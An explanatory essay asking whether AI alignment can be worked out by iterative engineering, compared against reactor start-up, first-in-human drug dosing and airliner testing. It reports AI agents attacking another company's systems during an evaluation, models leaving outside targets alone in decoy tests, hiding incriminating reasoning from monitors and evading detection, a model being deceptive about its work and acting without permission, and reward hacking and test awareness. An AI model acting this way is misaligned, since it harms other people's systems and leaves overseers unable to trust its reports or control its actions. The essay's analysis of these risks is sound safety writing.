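# Is AI alignment an iterative engineering problem, and what would iterative safety work require?

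## What does it mean to call alignment an iterative engineering problem?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits they accept. In most branches of engineering, people have reached safety by iteration. They build something, test it, watch it fail, repair it and build again. To call alignment an iterative engineering problem is to claim that this process can also make AI systems safe, including systems far more capable than today's. The claim matters most whenever a developer has trained and tested one model and is about to train a stronger one, because the developer then needs to know how much it can learn about the new model from the existing one.

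OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced this situation in August 2026. The month before, its AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after introducing new safety and security requirements. This approach assumes that behaviour in small runs is a fair guide to behaviour in a large one, though OpenAI's *How we think about safety and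 alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does a little better. The developer chooses the data, the algorithm and the measure of success, but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. It results from a very large number of these adjustments.

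Most of the computing goes into pretraining. Developers collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and audio, and the model learns the patterns in billions or trillions of examples. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but which developers have not yet adapted to a particular use.

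In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. The score may come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. A model can learn to score well without doing what the task's designers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking. Alignment work can begin before post-training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists improvements for GPT-6 Astra that range from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in RL.

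Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so development is iterative even before the model is deployed. Deployment then generally happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, where the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, where people outside the company get access. There is a safety review between stages. During training, when alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour. After release, developers gather feedback and fine-tune the model again without repeating pretraining.

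Some faults are much harder to fix than others, because a developer can redo some post-training fairly easily but cannot readily repeat months of pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how companies develop, test and safeguard their most advanced models is limited, especially for models they use internally.

### The loop, stage by stage

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, writes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people in most technical fields work iteratively, which means they try out a design, look for what goes wrong, and keep changing it until nothing does.

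An electric kettle can switch itself off by sending steam down a channel to a metal strip, which bends in the heat and cuts the current. A manufacturer builds a prototype of such a kettle and boils it repeatedly on a test bench. After several hundred boils, the kettle fails to switch off and burns out its heating element. An engineer opens it and finds that limescale has narrowed the channel, so too little steam reaches the strip. She widens the channel and runs the whole test again. The firm starts on its next product, a large urn for canteens, only after the kettle passes.

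She could instead have added a timer that cuts the current after four minutes. A full kettle would also have passed the test that way, but the channel would have stayed blocked, and a kettle with one cup of water in it might still have boiled dry. The firm could not have told the timer from the repair by looking at the test results alone.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident followed the same stages. The company turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running into decoy tests, to see whether a model would target the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, did so in 56% of the tests with its production safeguards off. Astra, the next model, never did. This is an impressive turn of the loop, but the cause of the failure is much less clear than it was with the kettle. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of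 alignment work and does not separate their effects. It is hard to tell from a score of zero whether the company did the equivalent of widening the kettle's channel or fitting a timer.

### Five conditions

Each stage of the loop takes something for granted. Spelled out, the loop produces safety only if:

1. the people running it can see failures;
2. they, and everyone else, can survive those failures;
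3. they can find the causes and repair them;
4. the lessons transfer to the next system;
5. they have time to learn before they take the next step.

Failures can be hard to see because a fault can be hidden without being fixed. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers write code that fails silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. He thinks RL from human feedback has the same flaw, since it rewards whatever looks good to the rater and so leaves behind the faults that raters tend to overlook. This argument from incentives does not establish how large the effect is, but there is some evidence that a better-behaved model can be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but less likely to put incriminating information into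 its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer. Astra could also sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer rules in its other evaluations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also hide faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A model that recognised a decoy and left it alone would get the same score as a model with no tendency to attack anything.

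A kettle element that burns out on a test bench harms nobody, but with a sufficiently powerful AI system, surviving a failure becomes the central worry. *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay of March 2026, notes that systems able and inclined to take over the world would not give anyone another chance. Its critics and supporters alike have to reckon with a first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe. Below that level, survival depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings, including what it can reach and how well other people have protected their own systems. The essay therefore calls for strong defences to limit the damage from failures, which it considers probably inevitable.

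Repair means fixing the cause of a problem, not just removing the symptom. This is hard for AI developers because the inner workings of their models are poorly understood. An engineer cannot open up a model and find the cause of a fault, but she can change the training and test again. Wentworth thinks one of the likelier routes to disaster is that an organisation notices a problem, tries to train it away, and only stops it from showing. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* sets a stricter standard than passing a test. Ideally, developers would train no new model until they could show that the current one is adequately aligned and that they understand why.

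Transfer is the degree to which what a developer learns from one system holds for a more capable one. A canteen urn may use the same switch as a kettle, but it holds ten times the water and stays hot all day, so the kettle's test results apply only in part. AI developers have had reason to be cautious about transfer even between successive models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking permission. Anthropic found a milder problem in Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour had increased, including overly independent action when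 the model was operating a computer, but not enough to change the decision to release it.

In the GPT-6.1 case, good behaviour did not carry over to a close successor, but the tests carried over well enough to catch the change before public release. It therefore helps to distinguish lessons about how a model behaves from lessons about how to assess its behaviour, because one kind may apply to more later models than the other. Neither is certain to keep applying. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

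Engineers need time to understand a failure they have seen, and some failures take time to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its harm slowly, across whole populations, so no laboratory trial would have shown the problem. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale, and the public's use of leaded petrol became that test. For frontier models, the time between releases can be very short. Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6 Astra's successor was up for release less than a month after it.

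All five conditions are matters of degree, and several depend on the size of the step, meaning the increase in capability, access or autonomy from one tested system to the next. With a smaller step, earlier lessons are more likely to still apply, and people are more likely to survive a failure. Smaller steps help less with visibility, because if a model's faults are already hidden, a developer can take many small steps without seeing them.

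### Three practices that share a word

A developer that describes its work as iterative may mean any of three things.

Calling alignment an iterative engineering problem may mean that alignment work repairs faults in today's models. For example, users find that a chatbot invents sources or falls for a certain trick, and the developer retrains it and tests it again. People sometimes call this kind of research "iterative alignment", and a footnote in *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* warns against confusing it with iteration on systems more capable than people. These repairs improve the current model, but they make the next one safer only to the extent that they transfer to it.

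A developer that calls alignment an iterative engineering problem may mean that it releases systems in sequence and learns from how people use them, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. This reveals failures that no laboratory would have thought to look for. But each release may still differ greatly from the last, so releasing systems in sequence doesn't ensure that the steps are small.

Or it may mean that a developer raises capability in increments, tests at each one, and waits for the results before starting the next. Of the three practices, this is the closest to what the kettle maker did by waiting to start on the urn. OpenAI's August pause is a partial example. The company held off on a large run, gathered evidence on smaller ones, and then went ahead, but it decided during the pause, rather than beforehand, what standard the large run had to meet.

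A developer can do any one of these without the others. It could patch its chatbot every week and then train a successor with ten times the computing power. It could release a new model every month while its staff used a far stronger, unreleased one. It could also scale up its models in small, tested steps without releasing any of them.

That leaves two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether the method could work, meaning that the five conditions can hold for systems much more capable than today's. The second is whether developers actually use it, testing each increment, or only repair and release. Wentworth addresses the first. He argues that if iterative design can handle alignment, humanity probably survives, so researchers should focus on the cases where it cannot. The March 2026 essay accepts this reasoning but objects that he treats the loop's success as fixed,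 when developers can do a lot to bring it about by taking smaller steps and waiting longer between them. If the essay is right, whether the method can work depends partly on whether developers use it, because a method that would have worked in small steps may fail if developers don't take them.

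## How do other engineering fields advance by small, tested steps?

Fields where a failure can kill people routinely advance in small steps, with time to learn between them. Reactor operators, drug researchers and aircraft makers all have to run something dangerous at full strength for the first time, and they work up to it in stages. Many of these stages end at a hold point, fixed in advance, where work stops until the system passes stated tests. Agreeing to be careful is easier than settling how far to go in one step, what to measure before the next, and who can call a halt. The three fields have settled these questions with very different degrees of success.

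### Starting a reactor

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If k is below 1, each chain of splittings dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

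Even a reactor well below critical contains some neutrons, because uranium emits a few spontaneously and each starts a short chain. Suppose this source releases S neutrons in each generation. At any moment the reactor holds those S, plus kS descended from the previous release, plus k²S from the one before that, and so on. The sum is S/(1 − k), so the reactor multiplies its source by M = 1/(1 − k).

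| k | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |

Raising k from 0.80 to 0.90 doubles the neutron count, and a further rise of only half that size, to 0.95, doubles it again. A graph of the raw count therefore gets steeper and steeper, and nobody could tell by eye where the count will diverge. But 1/M equals 1 − k, so it falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero exactly when the reactor goes critical. If each layer of fuel adds 0.05 to k, a crew that has seen 1/M drop from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.10 knows that two more layers will make the reactor critical.

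Real readings are less tidy. The US Department of Energy (DOE) training text *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) has an example in which an operator pulls out a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, 2 inches at a time. The counter shows 50 counts per second at the start, then 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. Operators rarely know the true strength of the source, so they plot the starting count divided by each new count. This ratio falls from 1 to 0.91, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.10. The solution, in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), puts the critical position at about 13 inches.

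A line through only the first two points, however, reaches zero at 22 inches. An operator who trusted that line and pulled the rod straight to 15 inches would have passed the critical point unexpectedly. From the third point onwards, a line through each new pair of readings reaches zero close to 13 inches. The operator needs several small steps just to locate the critical point. She also has to wait after each step for the count to settle, which usually takes a minute or two and takes longer as the reactor gets closer to critical.

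Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago used a version of this method in 1942 to build the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, from layers of graphite and uranium. They had already built thirty experimental piles too small to go critical, according to DOE's *The First Reactor* (1982). Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes how they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the full-sized pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. Because the pile was getting bigger as well as more reactive, Fermi divided the square of its effective radius by the foil's count. This index would have stayed constant in material that could only just sustain a chain reaction even in an infinitely large pile. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 229 at layer 29, 70 at layer 45, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A line through the last two values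 reaches zero, which marks the critical point, just before layer 56. Earlier readings gave rougher estimates. A line through layers 19 and 23 reaches zero at about layer 68, and a crew that relied on it could have built past the critical point. From layer 23 onwards, each successive pair in Fermi's table gives an estimate between 47 and 56, so the later errors were on the safe side.

The design calculations had erred the other way, and the group expected to need a complete sphere. They had hung a balloon-cloth bag around the pile so that they could pump out the air to boost the reaction if necessary. The pile went critical before the sphere was finished. A crew that trusted the drawings and took no readings would have kept adding fuel. Fermi's crew put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile well before the critical layer, and took them out once a day to check how close the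 pile was to going critical. Any one strip was enough to prevent a chain reaction.

On 2 December George Weil drew out the last control rod in stages, first to a 13-foot mark, then another foot, then six inches. Each time, Fermi correctly predicted where the pen recording the neutron count would level off. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod slammed in because someone had set its threshold too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon he ordered the rod out one more foot and predicted that the pen would keep climbing. It did, and the reactor ran for 28 minutes. The team had several ways to stop it. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three people stood above the pile with a cadmium solution.

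Fermi's first attempt to reach criticality took place in the middle of a city, and it worked partly because the neutron intensity rose slowly. With all the cadmium out, k was only about 1.0006, and the intensity took roughly a minute to double. A small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late, and without this delay the same excess would have doubled the intensity within seconds. Fermi had good instruments and a sound theory, but the reaction was also slow enough for a person to follow with a slide rule.

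The modern procedure is recognisably his. *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) sets out what staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, consider an acceptable start-up. Operators predict the critical position beforehand, keep a 1/M plot, and generally load fuel so that each new piece adds less reactivity than the one before. Unexpected multiplication is a reason to stop loading. Once the reactor is critical, they raise power in steps, with major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full power. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, designated people must approve the results at each of the first three levels before power goes any higher. The NRC expects around nine months of testing before fuel loading and three months of start-up tests, and wants a justification for anything much shorter. Its guide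 is not binding, but an operator who departs from it must show another way of meeting the binding regulations.

Georgia Power followed this pattern at Vogtle 3, a new American reactor. It went critical on 6 March 2023 and reached full power on 29 May, with tests at 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% power, according to Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023). Start-up exposed several problems in new types of equipment, and the company began fixing them on the near-identical Unit 4 before that reactor started.

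France's Flamanville 3 took much longer, fifteen months from first chain reaction to full power. ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, records the first chain reaction on 3 September 2024. The next day a carelessly executed step set off an automatic shutdown signal, and ASNR inspectors returned in January 2025 to check whether the operator, EDF, had learned from it. EDF needed the regulator's approval to go above 25% power. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) gave that approval on 31 January, based on the test results so far. After spot checks at higher power, ASNR (2025) cleared the reactor on 12 December 2025 to go above 80%. EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025) reports that it reached 100% two days later.

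Skipping the procedure has killed people. At Los Alamos in 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a plutonium core and died from the radiation. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a near-critical assembly with the same core, using only a screwdriver to hold its parts at a safe distance. The screwdriver slipped, and the radiation killed him in nine days. Both men knew how to approach criticality, but they relied on their hands alone to limit the last step. In 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test that called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. Power fell far below that, and they went ahead at about 200, with several protective systems off. Around thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands.

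### First doses in people

Drug researchers start with a dose well below any that harmed animals and raise it gradually, watching for harmful effects. They have no measure as good as 1/M, which reactor operators use to predict when a reactor will go critical.

Many cancer trials raise doses in small, tested steps by the "3+3" rule. Before the trial begins, the researchers fix a list of doses and decide which side effects are severe enough to count as dose-limiting. They give the lowest dose to three patients. If none has a dose-limiting effect, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them is affected. If two or more patients at any level are affected, escalation stops, and the researchers treat a lower dose as the highest tolerable one. The percentage increases get smaller as the danger gets closer,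 as they do when fuel is added to a reactor. A traditional set of increases is 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%, so a trial starting at 10 milligrams would go to 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93.

Under this rule, a trial moves to a higher dose if none of the first three patients is seriously harmed, or if one is and the next three are not. If a dose seriously harms a fraction p of patients, the probability that the trial moves past it is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵. That is 91% for a dose that harms 10% of patients, 49% for one that harms 30%, and 17% for one that harms half. If the trial moves past a dose that is too harmful, the next group will probably reveal the mistake, but only after more patients are harmed. Rare harms are even harder to catch, because a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred has a 94% chance of not appearing in a group of six. This is one reason developers test a drug in hundreds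 and then often thousands of people before they can sell it.

The rule also depends on researchers seeing what happened to one group before they treat the next. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to stimulate certain immune cells. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and all six had received the drug by the time the first became seriously unwell. Their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory signals, and within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

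The dose looked like a small step, but nobody had allowed time to find out whether it was. If the researchers had waited long enough after dosing the first man, there would have been one casualty instead of six. A British government expert group, chaired by Gordon Duff, also found that the step had not been small. It estimated that the dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the drug's targets in the body, so the men had started close to the maximum effect. Later laboratory work suggested that the monkeys had not had the same reaction because the type of immune cell that caused it in humans carries the molecule TGN1412 acts on, but in those monkeys it does not. The safety margin of 500 gave little protection because it was based on the wrong species, which is a simple example of the problem of transfer.

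The Duff group recommended dosing people one at a time in such trials, with enough time between them to watch for reactions. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have an effect in humans, as well as on what animals could tolerate. European regulators put both ideas into guidance in 2007. The guidance did not prevent a death in Rennes, France, in January 2016, when a volunteer fell ill after several daily doses of an experimental painkiller. He went to hospital in the evening, early enough to warn staff against further dosing, but they gave the other men in his group another dose the next morning. Regulators then tightened the guidance again, with more attention to repeated doses and to rules for stopping a trial.

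Much of drug regulation was a response to disasters. In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died from a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which its maker had not tested for toxicity. The next year Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women, harmed some 10,000 children worldwide before stricter laws followed in the 1960s. But testing takes time. A successful drug commonly spends much of a decade in human trials, and some patients die waiting for medicines that turn out to work.

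### Airliners

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it can fly safely. Test pilots begin near the middle of the predicted envelope and push outwards a little at a time, and engineers check the data before the pilots go further.

One danger they look for is flutter, in which air flowing over a wing amplifies its vibrations until the wing tears apart. Engineers first calculate the speed at which this should happen. The crew then flies at a series of increasing speeds, shakes the structure at each one, and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. If it dies away more slowly at each higher speed, the aircraft is getting closer to flutter, much as a falling 1/M means a reactor is getting closer to critical. But this warning is less dependable than 1/M. Michael Kehoe, in a history of flutter testing for NASA, cautioned that engineers cannot reliably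 extrapolate these measurements to higher speeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. So engineers also rely on margins. American rules require a design to be free of flutter up to 15% beyond its maximum dive speed, and its structure to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

The regulator then certifies the design, and airlines discover faults that the tests missed. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the breakup. Flights resumed in March, though no one knew the cause. The modifications had not fixed the fault, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21.

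This time investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into it under pressure and released it, to simulate flights, until the metal split. The cause was metal fatigue, which started at an opening in the cabin wall. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but on a section that engineers had already put under unusually high pressure to prove its strength. That earlier test had made the metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal of the aircraft in service. The Comet returned to regular passenger service in 1958, after a redesign.

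Aviation has since made this kind of inquiry routine. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators should publish their findings. The resulting aircraft are very safe, but when the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared AI to the turbojet in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the editors added that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

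Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an experienced industry can misjudge a step. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. The next summer American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It could then certify the MAX as an amended version of an approved type, and airlines could move their 737 pilots to it with little training. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions.

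The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To make the MAX handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS acted only at high speed, moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let it act on one sensor that measured the wing's angle to the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Some certification officials did not know how powerful it had become, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

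A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar failure and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again for twenty months. An investigation by the US House transportation committee found that competition with Airbus had put heavy pressure on Boeing's costs and schedule. No single change to the MAX looked very large, but the limit on MCAS had more than quadrupled, and nobody reassessed the result as if it were a new system.

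### What the three procedures share

When these procedures work, someone has fixed the size of each step beforehand in a unit related to the danger, such as layers of fuel, milligrams or knots. Boeing judged the 737 MAX by how closely it resembled the older 737 and how little retraining pilots would need, which had little to do with how far a faulty sensor could move the tail. Nuclear regulators also assess changes to old designs, but they start with the size of the change. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* distinguish three types of power increase at existing plants, one of which covers increases of less than 2%.

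The best teams also predict the result of a step before they take it. Because Fermi said beforehand where the pen would stop, he could find out he was wrong while the pile was still safe, and a wrong prediction would have been a reason to halt even if nothing bad had happened. The TGN1412 team also predicted the result, that the dose would be harmless, but they treated the other five men before they could check this against the first man's response.

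The fields differ most in how good their warnings are. In a reactor, 1/M follows from well-understood physics and reaches zero at criticality, and taking a reading hurts nobody. A wing's damping is a decent guide to flutter, but it sometimes fails abruptly. In a drug trial, the warning is often an injury, so researchers can only try to keep it mild and confined to one person. Anyone who proposes hold points for AI training will have to say which of these warnings their measurements resemble.

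A warning is useful only if someone with the authority to stop the work is willing to do so. At Flamanville, the reactor stayed below 25% power until a regulator was satisfied, so delaying the decision was safe. The MAX, by contrast, kept flying unless someone intervened, and the FAA chose not to ground it for more than four months after the first crash.

Finally, these fields publish what went wrong, though rarely right away. Fermi's report stayed secret until 1951. The Comet inquiry was public from the start, and every manufacturer could read how a pressurised cabin fails. Boeing and Douglas brought out their jets a few years later and came to dominate the market that de Havilland had opened with the Comet.

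## Why do many researchers and developers think alignment can be worked out step by step?

People who think developers can work out alignment step by step usually expect each new AI system to be much like the last. If so, faults in today's models are worth studying, and dangerous abilities should appear gradually enough for someone to notice them. These people disagree about much else, including whether today's language models have much to do with the machines that people worry about.

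### The current model as a guide to the next

OpenAI used to expect that AI would solve only toy problems until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work, suddenly arrived and transformed the world. A developer who expects this can only prepare by treating weak systems as though they were already dangerous. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, partly by releasing it.

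OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A fault that users find in a weak model usually does limited harm while the developer fixes it, and gradual releases give everyone else time to adapt. But the company is cautious about lessons from earlier models, and it warns against assuming that current training methods produce alignment by default. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might give such a model only to trusted users, or keep it in-house and release the tools the model developed.

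Much depends on what "continuous" means. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) was written in a personal capacity and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it stays on the trend that earlier data suggested. Progress can be continuous in this sense even if the trend is steep. OpenAI expects the future world to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, with the transformation beginning within a few years. The essay argues that being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make anyone safer in it.

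How often a developer tests new systems matters at least as much as whether capabilities grow smoothly. Suppose some capability steadily doubles every four months. It would grow by about 19% between tests for a developer that tests a new system every month, and eightfold for one that does so once a year. The developer that tests monthly has a much better chance of learning something that still applies to its next system.

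Steady growth in ability can also abruptly change what is safe. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes "phase changes", which are points between one model and the next where existing precautions stop working or no longer suit the threat. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may all have been examples. He mainly fears a future change in which safety methods fail just as failures become much more dangerous, and he considers this quite likely because greater capability would cause both.

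Fermi's team faced something similar when one ordinary layer of fuel took their nuclear reactor past the critical point. But they could tell from a measurement that this was coming. Alignment researchers have no measurement that good, so gradual progress is less reassuring for them.

Mowshowitz also dislikes the way people remember GPT-2. The fears about it look silly now, he argues, but nobody knew that at the time, and holding the model back let OpenAI find out while it could still change its mind. Even so, he supports releasing models at current levels of capability, provided developers take proper precautions and use what they learn to decide when to stop. He suspects that OpenAI releases models mainly for commercial reasons, and that for now this also happens to be the right choice for safety.

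### Why lessons might carry over

The case for working out alignment step by step is stronger if future systems are the same kind of system as today's. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, assumes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that they will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods now and expect much of what they learn to remain relevant. The same assumption leads Barak to doubt that a safety method will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on current ones, which is a reason not to rely on methods that are expected to work only on later systems.

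Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gives a more detailed argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He lists eleven ambitious ways researchers have tried to improve AI, including networks that edit their own weights. Most don't work very well, and those that do are usually compatible with existing alignment methods.

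One of Pope's examples is a learned optimiser, an algorithm that has learned how to adjust a network's weights. Engineers who first trained it on correct answers might have to retrain it before it worked well with human feedback. Pope calls such difficulties "ordinary engineering challenges", which take time to solve but don't make everything engineers have learned so far useless.

Pope also rejects a comparison pessimists often make between training and evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training for one goal can produce a mind with another. Pope replies that evolution could shape only how humans learn and what their brains find rewarding, not act directly on what they came to value. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness for it to reinforce. Developers,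 by contrast, adjust the model itself, using data full of human values. In Pope's view, people crave ice cream because eating it rewards them, so the practical lesson is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

Pope concedes that this isn't easy, because developers often use a reward function that a model has learned from examples, and they don't know its exact shape. This is the same problem as in Wentworth's error dashboard, since a developer cannot avoid rewarding bad behaviour that nobody recognises.

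Pope's broad prediction has held up fairly well, since developers still use later versions of the same alignment methods on reasoning models and agents. But he was writing about models that learned mostly by predicting human text, with a little RL afterwards. Developers now use far more RL, which weakens his argument that models will resemble people because they learn from human text. His examples also show only that old methods can be applied to new systems, where they may give worse results, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

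Yann LeCun rejects the premise that future systems will be scaled-up versions of today's. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs a company called AMI Labs. In 2023 he told TIME that language models were an off-ramp on the road to truly intelligent machines. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but he says in a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), that this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks today's systems lack a world model, which would let them plan by predicting what will happen next from the state of the world and a possible action. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he repeated the criticism in Seoul in October 2026, saying that language models don't reliably understand physical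 laws or foresee the consequences of actions.

If LeCun is right, studying the faults of language models will reveal much less about the systems that matter most, so his confidence must rest on something else. In the TIME interview he proposes building objectives into a system so that it cannot, by construction, produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than critics suppose. Barak also wants AI systems to follow detailed rules, interpreted reasonably, and compares them to laws. But he says nobody yet knows how to make a model comply as reliably as high-stakes uses require. LeCun's guardrails belong to a design that he says doesn't exist yet, so they are a research proposal, and nobody can yet test them and fix their faults.

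### How much time there will be

LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines. On a slide that appears in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he likens worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, nearly two decades before a turbojet aircraft flew. In 2023 he added that nobody would have flown a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He said airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and TIME's editors added that lives were lost along the way.

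LeCun has since become more confident. Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, quotes him as saying that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear, and he opposed calls to slow down. It is odd to use the jet comparison while opposing a slowdown, because the comparison was reassuring due to the decades spent making jets safe.

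The incidents of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed test environments and poor oversight. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. OpenAI's decoy tests suggest otherwise, since GPT-5.6 Sol often went after systems outside its task. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That was also true of the Comet crashes, but engineers learned what to do differently by studying the wreckage.

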